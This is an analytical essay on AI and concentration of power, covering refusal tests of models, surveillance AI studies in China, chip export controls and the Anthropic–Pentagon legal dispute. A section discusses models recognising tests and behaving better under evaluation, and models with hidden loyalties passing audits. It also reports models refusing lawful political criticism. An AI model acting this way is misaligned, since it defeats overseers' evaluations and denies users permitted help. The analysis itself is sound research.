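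Models' refusals sometimes closely match what a government would want. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) reports that Chinese-developed models refuse anti-government requests most often when the result could bring people together for collective action. They also refused 42% of anti-government requests with little potential to mobilise anyone. Three of the models correctly classified about 95% of this low-risk criticism when asked, so these refusals don't seem to result from confusing the two kinds of request.

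A milder version of the problem appears in widely sold models. The Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its content decisions, tested ten commercial models for *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). The models refused 34% of requests for material critical of governments in restrictive countries, compared with 14% for permissive countries.

The form of a test can also change the result. *AuAu* (2026) compared 17 models from China, Europe, Russia and the United States. All agreed substantially with authoritarian statements in psychological questionnaires but expressed such views much less in realistic tasks. Models from authoritarian countries were no more authoritarian than the rest on these measures. A ministry that screened models with a questionnaire could easily reject the wrong ones.

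A model that refused every request would get a perfect score on Hall's test but would not help anyone organise a lawful protest. A good test of whether AI protects democracy would therefore need to include requests from the opposition as well as from the ruler.

### When a model recognises a test

AI models may behave better when they know they are being tested. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's finding that this model could often distinguish tests from real use, even when it didn't mention doing so. Claude Opus 4.8 said it suspected a test more often than other recent models did, according to his *Claude Opus 4.8*. Anthropic responded by trying the model inside the company and using test environments that it believed the model could not tell from real work. The results looked good, although Mowshowitz doubts that this counts as solving the problem. He had earlier agreed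 with Anthropic that test awareness was not yet distorting results much.

Suppose a model refuses 95% of repressive requests when it recognises a test and 60% when it doesn't, and it recognises four out of five tests. Testers would measure a refusal rate of 88%, but the model would refuse only 60% of repressive requests from officials using it for real work. Testers could find this gap by comparing the tests the model recognised with those it didn't, but only if they knew which were which.

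The problem is worst for hidden loyalties, because a model that secretly serves someone has a reason to behave well during an audit. One reason models did so well on crude requests to build a police state could be that these are easier to recognise as tests than a dull programming task.

Training on a test can also distort its results. Hall's newsletter, Free Systems, reports that Anthropic now uses his scenarios to train and evaluate its models, and that Opus 4.8 did better on them. The training may have made the model less willing to help with repression in general, or it may have taught it to refuse requests that look like Hall's. Hall wants new scenarios that companies cannot see in advance, which would help show which happened.

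### Versions that outsiders cannot test

A developer's published rules describe the model it sells to the public. They don't show what a privately modified version would do. Anthropic, for example, uses a version of Claude Opus 5 without safeguards for its own tests. Anthropic also ran most of the evaluations of the public version.

Hall acknowledges that his test could not detect the power of a company leader who can change a model at will. He also thinks that a chief executive or a powerful official will always be able to bypass a model's safeguards. Forethought's coup scenarios centre on these people, so the tests show more about ordinary users than about the users who matter most for power concentration.

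Modifying a model isn't always necessary, because an organisation that uses one can usually give it standing instructions that apply to every request. Hall gave the models no standing instructions, and Martorell and colleagues used a single sentence telling each model to be a helpful assistant. A security service would write its own instructions, and could also retrain an open-weight model.

A better test would examine the version that an army or ministry runs, with its real instructions. Inspectors could then record a digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the model's file that changes if anyone alters the file, and check it again on unannounced visits. Governments seldom give outsiders the access this would require, and inspectors would have to repeat the tests after every update.

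### How far along the policy chain

Experiments on models avoid the main difficulty in judging policies, which is that no one can observe what would have happened without the policy. Researchers can send the same requests to two versions of a model that differ only in one safeguard. By the usual statistical standards, about 80 requests to each version would be enough to detect a rise in refusals from 60% to 80%. They could run this test in an afternoon, whereas the hypothetical study of seizures of power needed 4,700 country-years in each group.

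These experiments provide strong evidence about intermediate outcomes, such as the share of harmful requests that a model refuses or the share of planted objectives that auditors find. They also provide some evidence on compliance. A company may publish a rule against helping with repression, but Hall's results show that its model can still break the rule in routine programming work. The experiments do not test whether a legislature will adopt a testing law or whether an army will keep safeguards that its commander dislikes, because those outcomes depend on institutions that no test of a model includes.

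The link between an intermediate outcome and the final one is also weaker than a high refusal rate suggests. Suppose a model refuses 95% of illegal orders and a ruler's staff make 20 independent attempts at the same one. The chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. In practice the staff would learn from each refusal and might need fewer attempts. A human officer who hears the same illegal order for the twentieth time can report it to a court or a newspaper, but a model that starts each conversation afresh has no record of the earlier attempts. Refusal rates would therefore be more useful to legislators if agencies also had to keep records of refused orders and show them to someone outside the chain of command.

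## Observational studies of surveillance and chip export controls

Tests on AI models don't cover the police forces and ministries that use them, but researchers can study those institutions through their records. Chinese police have bought facial-recognition software for more than a decade, and the United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022. Nobody assigned either policy at random, so researchers have to estimate its effects from observational data, and finding a fair comparison is the main difficulty.

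### Comparing places without an experiment

A hypothetical country has 100 restive districts and 100 calm ones. Facial recognition software cuts protests by a quarter wherever it is used, from 20 a year to 15 in a restive district and from 4 to 3 in a calm one. The police buy it for 80 of the restive districts and 20 of the calm ones. Districts with the software then average 12.6 protests a year, and districts without it average 7.2. A researcher who compared only these two averages would conclude that the software raises protest by 75%.

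This is confounding, in which a third factor affects both who gets the treatment and the outcome. Confounding can also make a good testing law look harmful in conditional forecasts. Comparing restive districts only with each other would solve the problem in this example, but real data don't label districts as restive or calm.

Researchers can also compare each district with its own past, which removes the influence of anything about the district that stays the same. This can mislead too, because police tend to buy surveillance software after a year with unusually many protests. If protests jump from 20 to 30, the police buy the software, and protests then fall back to 20 on their own, the software will seem to have cut them by a third. Researchers usually correct for this with a method called difference-in-differences. They find districts that had the same rise in protests but didn't buy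 the software, and subtract the change in those districts from the change in the districts that did. The method assumes that both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

A natural experiment is better still, because who is exposed depends on something unrelated to the outcome, such as the weather or an administrative deadline.

### Facial recognition and protest in China

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), the best-known study of AI and repression, uses weather data to test whether unrest leads Chinese police to buy facial-recognition AI, and whether the AI then reduces unrest. The researchers took 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 from a database of news reports. They also identified 28,023 contracts that police and other security agencies had signed with facial-recognition companies, out of almost three million government contracts.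 They matched the events and contracts by quarter and by prefecture, an administrative area that usually consists of a city and the surrounding countryside.

Police bought more surveillance technology after unrest. In a typical comparison, about 18 more incidents in one quarter were followed by roughly 0.7 more contracts in the next. Purchases rose only slightly before the unrest, so police seem to have been responding to it.

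But something else, such as a local economic slump, might have caused both the unrest and the spending, so Beraja and colleagues used only the part of unrest that they could predict from the weather. Weather affects whether people come out to protest, and officials can't control it. An algorithm searched for predictors among 18 weather measures, such as thunder and visibility, and combinations of those measures with unrest elsewhere in China on the same day. This nearly doubled the estimated effect. Weather alone predicted local unrest only weakly, so the result depends on the combinations with unrest elsewhere.

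The example of the 200 districts shows why the researchers couldn't measure the effect of AI on protest by counting protests in places that had bought it. Instead, they tested whether weather that favoured protest produced less unrest where police already had more AI, and found that it did. Such weather had about a quarter less effect in prefectures whose stock of police AI was one standard deviation larger. The reduction was at least half when police had bought cameras as well as software, while cameras alone made no noticeable difference.

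The estimate is imprecise. With all the control variables, the reduction is 28%, but the standard errors imply a plausible range of about 2% to 54%. Beraja and colleagues acknowledge that the stock of AI, unlike the weather, was not close to random. Police forces that buy more AI may also run more informants or make more arrests.

Two checks make this less worrying. The result barely changed when the researchers took police hiring into account. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no statistically significant effect on unrest, which suggests that the result doesn't just reflect well-run local government. But the second check is weaker than it seems, because the effects of police AI and other AI differ by only about 1.5 to 1.7 standard errors if the two estimates are treated as independent, short of the usual 1.96 threshold for statistical significance.

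Censorship could distort the counts if it hid more protests from reporters in places with more surveillance. Beraja and colleagues reply that censors have generally left local unrest alone and that the results look similar for protests, demands and threats, which differ in how sensitive they are. This answer is reasonable, but nobody can check it directly.

The study also bears on whether AI can replace a ruler's subordinates. A year after buying the software, police departments hired fewer people, and more of the new recruits had desk jobs. The software seems to have replaced some patrol officers while increasing the need for people to interpret its output. *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence*, a commentary from the Peace Research Institute Oslo, points out that the Chinese state still relies on neighbourhood committees, local officials and informants.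 It adds that protests over land, wages and pollution continue, and that the movement against Covid lockdowns spread in 2022 despite extensive surveillance. This is compatible with Beraja and colleagues' estimate that the software removes a quarter of weather-driven unrest. They don't claim that AI is the main source of China's political stability.

They also found that repression helped the AI industry. Companies that won a police contract after local unrest produced about 10 more software products over the next two years, an increase of nearly 49%. These included products for customers outside government. The companies' chance of starting to export also tripled.

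### Who buys surveillance AI

Beraja, Kao and colleagues also studied exports. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2025) covers 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021, in which companies from 36 countries sold to buyers in 136. China had the most deals, with 250, followed by the United States with 215.

Because China might sell more of everything to autocracies, the researchers compared surveillance AI with other advanced products, such as robots and genomic equipment. Relative to those products, being an autocracy or weak democracy raised a country's chance of buying surveillance AI from China by about 22 percentage points. The difference was close to zero for American exports. Chinese aid didn't explain the pattern.

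The timing of the imports is the most suggestive evidence. According to the researchers' own summary in the Taipei Times (2024), autocracies and weak democracies tend to import Chinese surveillance AI in years of unrest, but not in the years before or after. These imports also coincide with less fair elections and other signs of democratic decline, but that doesn't show that the cameras caused the decline. A ruler who has decided to stay in power may buy cameras and harass the opposition in the same year, and would have harassed the opposition without the cameras.

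The data have other weaknesses. The researchers found most deals through company announcements and news reports, and they know the value of only about 5% of the deals, so a small trial can count as much as a national network. Their measure of unrest is also broad, covering 18.4 million events worldwide, including expressions of disapproval and official investigations as well as riots.

Established democracies also bought heavily from China, averaging 18.2 deals each in the sample of the 100 largest economies, compared with 8.5 for autocracies and weak democracies. The researchers found no decline in the quality of elections when established democracies made these purchases. Courts and a free press may have limited what the police could do with the technology, or it may have caused harm that election data don't record, such as the tracking of peaceful protesters.

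Carter and Carter, in *Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship*, studied 153 projects by the Chinese telecoms company Huawei in 64 countries between 2000 and 2017. For each country that received a project, they built a "synthetic control", a weighted combination of countries without projects that matched the country's past, and measured how far the two diverged afterwards. They found that the transfers helped autocracies censor the internet and repress people online. As with cameras, the effect depended on the institutions a country already had. Their method accounts for past trends better than for governments' intentions. A government that secretly plans a crackdown and orders the equipment for it will look just like its synthetic control until the crackdown begins.

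### From cameras to very capable AI

Facial recognition only puts names to faces. Officers still choose whom to watch, interpret the matches and make the arrests. Very capable AI could read everyone's messages, write the case files and decide whom the police should visit. That would include much of the desk work that Chinese police forces were recruiting for. Its effect on protest could then be far larger than a quarter.

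The effect could also be smaller than this suggests. If surveillance mainly depends on neighbourhood committees, faster desk work may add little, and protesters could use AI to organise and to hide. Language models sometimes refuse orders, which a camera system can't do, so studies of facial recognition provide evidence about replacing people but not about whether the AI that replaces them would obey. The most transferable finding is probably that police under pressure buy whatever tools are available. The contracts date from 2013 to 2019, before anyone sold a capable language model, so the size of the effect is a poor guide to the effects of newer AI.

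### The chip rules since October 2022

Amodei and others who want a coalition of democracies to stay ahead in AI treat chip export controls as one of its foundations. The controls have changed so often that the term refers to a different set of rules almost every year.

| Date | Main change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | The United States requires licences to sell China its most advanced AI chips and the equipment to make such chips |
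| October 2023 | Wider limits catch the slower-linked chips that Nvidia had designed for China after the first rule |
| December 2024 | New limits cover high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking equipment |
| April to August 2025 | Washington blocks Nvidia's H20, another chip designed for China, then allows it again |
| January 2026 | Officials begin to consider sales of the stronger H200 case by case |
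| November 2026 | Companies need a licence to supply data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese firms |

The Netherlands and Japan also restrict exports of chipmaking equipment. The Dutch government has never let ASML sell its most advanced machines to China, and this restriction predates the American rules. A study of the American rules alone would therefore attribute some of the Dutch restriction's effect to them.

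*Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China despite $2.4 billion in sales?* (Financial Express, 2026) lists the conditions attached to the January 2026 change, including a cap on Chinese sales at half the quantity sold to American customers, independent testing in the United States, and a 25% tariff on chips that pass through the country. Nvidia had lobbied for the sales, arguing that keeping American companies out would help their Chinese competitors. It still couldn't sell its newer Blackwell chips to China, according to *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* (The Straits Times).

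The November rule addresses a gap that had existed from the start. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, quotes earlier official advice that renting out computing power was not an export. A Chinese company could therefore use chips in, say, Malaysia that it would have needed a licence to buy. The rule applies to data centres that give such companies more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that the rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. It repeals a worldwide Biden-era licensing scheme that nobody had enforced.

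### Licences, deliveries and smuggling

The number of chips China has is hard to establish, even for legal sales. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) describes records that a House committee released in November. Officials approved the sale of more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, according to the records, but the chips are marked "Approved, not shipped".

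Eastland and Ford report in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba* that 272,000 of the approved chips were for four companies. Tencent had permission to buy 150,000, although the Pentagon had listed it more than a year earlier as linked to China's military. The Information, citing three unnamed people, reports in *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* that the head of the export-control bureau pressed staff to approve sales faster.

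In July, Li (2026) described deliveries of Nvidia's H200 chips to China as negligible in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to Chinese customers in the quarter that ended on 25 October, but in November about 600,000 H200s were still in Hong Kong waiting for Beijing's permission to enter the mainland, as Financial Express reports. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. On 17 November, Nvidia announced that it had stopped the shipments, without explaining why. At the end of 2026, American policy still allows some sales, but hardly any are taking place.

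Estimating China's computing power from licences would therefore badly overestimate it, while counting only legal deliveries might underestimate it. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of work by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, reports the firm's estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. That is around a million chips if each draws about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling. The summary doesn't explain the method, so the figure is more a lead to follow up than a measurement. If it is even roughly right, smuggling has supplied far more computing power than licensed sales have.

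Critics also argue that the controls have helped Chinese chipmakers by removing their strongest competitor. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quotes Chinese analysts who expect demand for cheap AI services to speed up the move to domestic chips. The newspaper has an interest in presenting the controls as futile, but the article also relays a CNBC report that tighter controls could widen the American lead through 2027.

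Beijing's treatment of the H200 is the best evidence for the stimulus argument, because a government that turns away chips its own companies want to buy must expect domestic chips to replace them. According to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026), a researcher at Georgetown University said that China had largely refused the deliveries even before Nvidia ended them. But China had been subsidising its chip industry for years before 2022, so some of its recent growth would have happened anyway. The episode also shows that lifting a control doesn't restore the earlier situation, so researchers can't learn what the 2022 rules did by watching what happens when Washington relaxes them.

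### What a lag of several months can show

Supporters usually defend the controls by pointing out that American companies still make the best models and have far more computing power. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the chip restrictions, not money. His statement is good evidence that the controls hindered DeepSeek, since he had little reason to flatter American policy, but it doesn't show how much.

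There are three main ways to measure the gap, and each answers a different question.

| Measure | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Chips that China makes | Progress towards self-sufficiency | Quality, smuggled chips and stockpiles |
| Computing power that China holds | Capacity to train models and serve users | Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad |
| Lag of Chinese models | How soon Chinese companies match American results | Why they are behind |

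The figures for chips are rough. In June 2025 the head of the export-control bureau told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, but the official was defending the controls and had an interest in a low estimate. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in 2025 that the United States had about three quarters of the computing power in the world's large AI clusters and China about 15%, but its data covered only a fraction of the clusters.

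Estimates of how far Chinese models lag behind American ones agree more closely. In January 2026, Epoch AI put the average lag since 2023 at seven months, with a range of four to 14, which is close to ChinaTalk's estimate of six to seven months. The lag of open-weight models is a separate measure because, although many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, some are American, and some Chinese models are closed.

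A lag of seven months does not reveal what the controls did, because the counterfactual lag could have been shorter, longer or the same.

| If the lag without controls would have been | Because | Then the controls |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Chinese companies had the money and staff to nearly catch up | Added 4 months |
| 7 months | They follow American releases at a steady distance | Changed nothing |
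| 9 months | The controls pushed them towards more efficient methods | Shortened the lag by 2 months |

Comparing the lag before and after the controls does little to show their effect. The first rules came out on 7 October 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT less than eight weeks later. Companies in both countries then changed their plans and spent far more on language models, so any effect of the rules is hard to separate from the effects of that shift.

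The rules also took time to have an effect. Chips that Chinese companies had already bought kept working, and until October 2023 the companies could still buy versions of Nvidia's chips with slower chip-to-chip connections. DeepSeek reported that it trained V3, the model behind much of its fame, on about 2,000 of these. Because the early rules allowed these chips, V3's success is weak evidence about the stricter rules that followed.

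A lag in months can also stay the same while the gap in ability grows. If the best American model gains 10 points a year on some test, a seven-month lag is a gap of about 6 points. At 20 points a year, the same lag is a gap of about 12. The effects of a chip shortage may also appear elsewhere first. A company can concentrate its chips on one excellent model and have too few left to serve its customers, in which case its best model's lag would not reflect most of the damage.

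### A comparison that could measure the effect

The November 2026 rule offers a better opportunity for study because it affects some Chinese developers much more than others. Companies that rent a lot of computing power abroad have to change their plans, while those that rely on chips in China don't. Researchers could record both groups' results now and compare how they change.

Suppose that companies that rent abroad take eight months to match a new American model and the others take ten. A year later, the first group takes twelve months and the second eleven. The first group's delay has grown by four months and the second's by one. The one-month increase is taken to reflect everything that affected both groups, such as faster American progress, so the rule would seem to have added the other three months.

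This estimate could go wrong in several ways. Chinese companies often publish their models, so if those renting abroad slow down, the others have less to copy and slow down too, and the comparison would understate the effect. Nvidia ended its licensed shipments in the same week the rule took effect, so researchers would also need to know which companies had been counting on H200s. There may be only ten or so serious developers in China, so one unusually good model could change the estimate.

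Comparing companies just above the rule's 750-chip threshold with those just below it would not isolate the rule's effect, because the two groups would differ in other ways. A company can stay below the threshold by renting 740 chips at one data centre and another 740 at an unconnected one, and the companies that do this will probably be the ones that most need the chips. The sudden rise in contracts for just under 750 chips would still be useful to inspectors as a sign of evasion.

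Researchers could also check the effect of the export controls by comparing fields of AI. Leading language models take far more computing power to train than many other kinds of AI, including most facial recognition systems. If the controls work as their supporters claim, China should have lost the most ground to the United States in the fields that need the most computing power. If it has fallen behind equally in every field, the cause is probably something else, such as a shortage of researchers or investment.

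Evidence of some effect of the rule on business will come sooner. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule came out. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or stop serving them. But lost contracts measure only compliance, because Chinese developers might replace the lost capacity with smuggled or domestic chips.

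### Whether slower AI means less repression

Even a perfect study that found chip controls had set Chinese AI back by a year wouldn't show that the controls had made anyone in China freer. This matters because advocates often present them as a defence against authoritarian misuse.

Export controls may not limit police surveillance, because the police use a small share of China's computing power and get priority access to it. Suppose China has 100 units of computing power and its security agencies use 10. If controls cut the total to 60, the agencies can keep their 10 while companies and universities absorb the whole loss. Chinese police also bought the tools in the facial-recognition study years before the chip rules existed, and such software doesn't need the most advanced chips. Scarcity might even strengthen the state's hold on the industry, because officials would decide who got the chips.

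The argument for export controls is stronger for AI that doesn't exist yet. A system that could read every conversation in a country and act on what it found might need enormous computing power to run, not just to train. A state short of chips would then have to watch fewer people or watch them less closely. This assumes that software doesn't become efficient enough to make up for the shortage before the system is built.

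Slower AI development could also make repression worse for a time. The findings from Chinese prefectures suggest that if the controls reduced economic growth and this led to protests, the police would buy more surveillance equipment. Beraja and colleagues' work on exports also suggests that an autocrat abroad who can't get Chinese cameras may turn to another supplier, since 36 countries export surveillance AI.

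Testing any of this requires records of repression itself, such as detentions, censorship or police visits, because a fall in protests may mean either that people have fewer grievances or that they are more afraid. Autocracies seldom publish such records. A narrower American policy might provide a test. In October 2019 the United States put several Chinese surveillance companies, including Hikvision and SenseTime, on a trade blacklist over repression in Xinjiang, which cut them off from many American components. Police forces that depended on those companies lost more access to technology than forces with other suppliers. If detentions then fell further in their prefectures than elsewhere, that would be some evidence that denying a state technology reduces repression. If the police switched to another supplier instead, procurement records should show it.

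## Case study: Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the United States government blacklisted Anthropic, an American AI company, after it refused to let the military use its models for two purposes. The case is unusually well documented because the two sides fought it in court and emails and memos became public.

### From contract to blacklist

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with the company. Anthropic's terms for the military always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine can kill without a person deciding on the attack. Judge Rita Lin set out this undisputed history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

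That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that surveillance law was not written with AI in mind. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. Lin later pointed out that Hegseth was treating the company as a danger to national security in the first threat and as essential to it in the second.

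Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. On 4 March the company received formal notices under two laws. That morning Emil Michael, the under secretary whose memo justified the designation, emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

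OpenAI had announced its own Pentagon agreement within hours of the break. The agreement allowed use for all lawful purposes, and its limits relied heavily on existing law and department policy. Amodei told his staff that the agreed safeguards were "safety theater". After widespread criticism, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in early March that the two sides would add wording against intentional surveillance of Americans, including with commercially acquired personal data. In July OpenAI said its contracts did not allow mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons or high-stakes automated decisions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

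On paper, OpenAI's limits look much like the ones that got Anthropic blacklisted. The Pentagon may have treated the two companies differently because it reads OpenAI's limits as adding little to what the law already requires. The word "intentional", for instance, leaves room for surveillance that an agency describes as incidental. Or officials may have objected less to Anthropic's limits than to its arguing about them in public, as Lin concluded.

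### Two rulings on the same events

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, because challenges under one of the two laws go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. Lin heard the other case in California, suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled against most of them on 27 August. On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, Judge Neomi Rao joined it and Judge Karen Henderson dissented, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic*.

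| | Lin, August | D.C. Circuit majority, September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, on defence purchasing | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of a 2018 supply-chain law |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What counts as a risk | Covert sabotage or subversion | Also "manipulating" a system, even without bad intent |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
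| Missing procedural steps | Violated the statute and the right to due process | Harmless, because they would not have changed the decision |

The first three rows show how both courts could be right about the label. Lin held that a company which openly refuses a contract term is not an adversary planning sabotage. The government no longer claimed that Anthropic could access a model or switch it off once the Pentagon had installed it, and the Pentagon tests each version before use. The D.C. Circuit applied a broader definition. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the majority distinguished Lin's reading of the statute before her and did not reject it.

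The last two rows are harder to reconcile. Two courts looked at largely the same emails and public statements but disagreed about why the officials had acted, and the difference between the statutes doesn't resolve that disagreement. Lin relied on the insults in the announcements and on their timing, the day after Amodei's public refusal. The majority found that the Pentagon cared about the contract term and not about Anthropic's campaigning for AI regulation.

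The majority's reasoning also matters for law-following AI. The judges treated the way Anthropic trains Claude as a possible risk in itself, because the training could constrain military operations. They noted that Claude had refused government users' requests more than once. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic's petition for a rehearing quotes the majority as holding that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". If so, a defence secretary could try to exclude a supplier on the same ground whether its model refuses legal or illegal orders. Congress could prevent this by requiring military AI to refuse unlawful orders, since a supplier that trained its model to do so would then be following the law.

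Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). Morse cites three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. For now, Lin's injunction blocks the first designation and the related agency measures, but the second law allows the Pentagon to keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' military work.

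### The argument for each side

The government's best argument is about democratic control, since citizens can vote out a president but not the head of a company. If Congress voted to arm an ally and a supplier with pacifist owners forbade the use of its software for that purpose, many people who sided with Anthropic would see a company overruling an elected legislature. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* says that the institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, filed the only outside brief for the government in the D.C. Circuit. The institute argued that a vendor able to withhold critical technology, or attach conditions to it, creates an operational risk even if it never intends sabotage. Michael also testified that Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon in December 2025 to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits,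 but a commander under attack can't wait for a company to answer.

This is a good reason to buy from another company, which the Pentagon was always free to do, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch. But it doesn't justify forbidding a firm that makes aircraft parts from using Claude in its payroll office, and the government conceded that Hegseth had no legal authority for that ban. Michael's description of the limits has also become broader. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him telling CNBC in November that Anthropic forbids battlefield management and weapons development, but according to Lin's order, Anthropic had given up all but two narrower restrictions.

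Anthropic had little power to veto military uses of Claude in practice, because it couldn't see how the military used the model and had no technical means of enforcing its terms. The limits were promises by the Pentagon, so they were less of a threat to military operations than Hegseth claimed. They also gave the public less protection than Anthropic's supporters might assume.

Anthropic's best argument is that "lawful" often means only that nobody has forbidden something yet. Legislators who never imagined that software could read everyone's records did not decide to allow it. When officials claim the right to every use that the law has not prohibited, they are making a decision that elected representatives have not made. However, Anthropic has not been elected to make that decision either, which is a problem for its argument.

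The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil-liberties group that supported Anthropic in court, wants neither side to decide how exposed Americans are to surveillance. In Homeland Security Newswire's *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic*, its analyst Matthew Guariglia objects to leaving this to closed-door negotiations between military officials and an AI company, and blames Congress for failing to pass privacy laws. He notes that Lin left open whether a company's choices about how others may use its technology are protected speech. Her First Amendment ruling protects Anthropic's public criticism, and the D.C. Circuit accepted the refusal of a contract term as a legitimate reason to exclude a supplier. A company that refused a term without public criticism might therefore have little First Amendment protection.

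Guariglia's conclusion seems right, and the strongest arguments on both sides support it. A statute would come from elected representatives, as the government's argument requires, and would address Anthropic's concern about missing limits. It would also bind the next supplier, which a contract with Anthropic could not do.

### Buying what the government cannot demand

The clearest missing limit is on personal data that the government buys. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled in *Carpenter v. United States* that police generally need a warrant to make a phone company hand over a week or more of a customer's location history. But many phone apps collect their users' locations, and data brokers sell the records. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it bought such data and did not believe *Carpenter* required a warrant for purchases. An older law stops phone and internet companies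 from voluntarily giving many customer records to the government, but it does not generally cover brokers. An agency can therefore buy location records from a broker without the warrant it would generally need to demand them from a phone company.

Until recently, staff time limited what an agency could do with the data. Suppose officials wanted a short profile of each of a million people, covering where they sleep, whom they meet and which protests they attend. At half an hour per person, the job would take 500,000 hours, or about 250 analysts working for a year. Enough copies of an AI model could do it in a day. This change could happen without a judge or legislator approving it, because the old limit was a shortage of staff rather than a law. Human analysts might also object or tell a journalist, which is a small-scale example of the dependence argument.

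The main proposal to close this gap is the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would bar agencies from buying from brokers any records they would need a court order to obtain directly. The House of Representatives passed it in April 2024 by 219 votes to 199, but the Senate never voted on it. Amodei has proposed a similar ban on buying bulk data. Opponents say such a ban would deprive the police and spies of information that advertisers, and even foreign governments, could still buy. That is a real drawback, but the police, unlike advertisers, can use the information to arrest people.

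A ban on purchases would leave agencies free to analyse data they already hold, public posts, and records they obtained for other purposes. Congress could add a rule on analysis, for example by requiring a warrant before an agency uses AI to compile a profile of a named American from several databases. This would burden investigators more than a ban on purchases, and inspectors would need records of every search to enforce it. But it would apply wherever the data came from, and it would restrict analysis, which AI has made easy to do in bulk.

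### Autonomous weapons and the courts

The law on autonomous weapons leaves even more to the executive. The Pentagon's main rule is a directive that requires these weapons to be designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It is department policy, so a defence secretary can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. A contract for all lawful uses would then allow whatever the new version allowed, within the laws of war. OpenAI says it supports legislation on the riskiest military uses. Such legislation would at least prevent a single official from changing the rule.

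Amodei has suggested giving a legal panel an off switch. American judges have been reluctant to take on anything like this role. In 2010 a federal judge dismissed a lawsuit over the planned killing of Anwar al-Awlaki, an American citizen in Yemen, partly because he thought such decisions belonged to the elected branches. Judges also cannot review each attack during a battle.

Courts could do more before and after the fighting. Congress could require a court to approve the standing rules for a weapon, such as which targets it may attack, where and for how long. The weapon would keep a record that officers could not alter, and judges would check afterwards whether it had stayed within the rules. The court that approves foreign-intelligence surveillance is a partial precedent. It usually hears only the government's side and has approved the great majority of requests, so a weapons court would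 need a lawyer whose job was to argue against the military. An off switch could act faster than a later review, but an enemy or anyone planning a coup would have a strong reason to attack it.

Someone also has to answer for an unlawful killing, but each person involved can blame the software. Congress could make the commander who deploys a weapon legally responsible for keeping it within the approved rules. Few officers would then want to deploy a weapon they didn't understand, and that may be the proposal's greatest benefit.

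Amodei's simpler proposal is to ban domestic use. Police don't face an enemy's autonomous army, so the military argument for speed is much weaker for policing. A court can also order a police department to stop.

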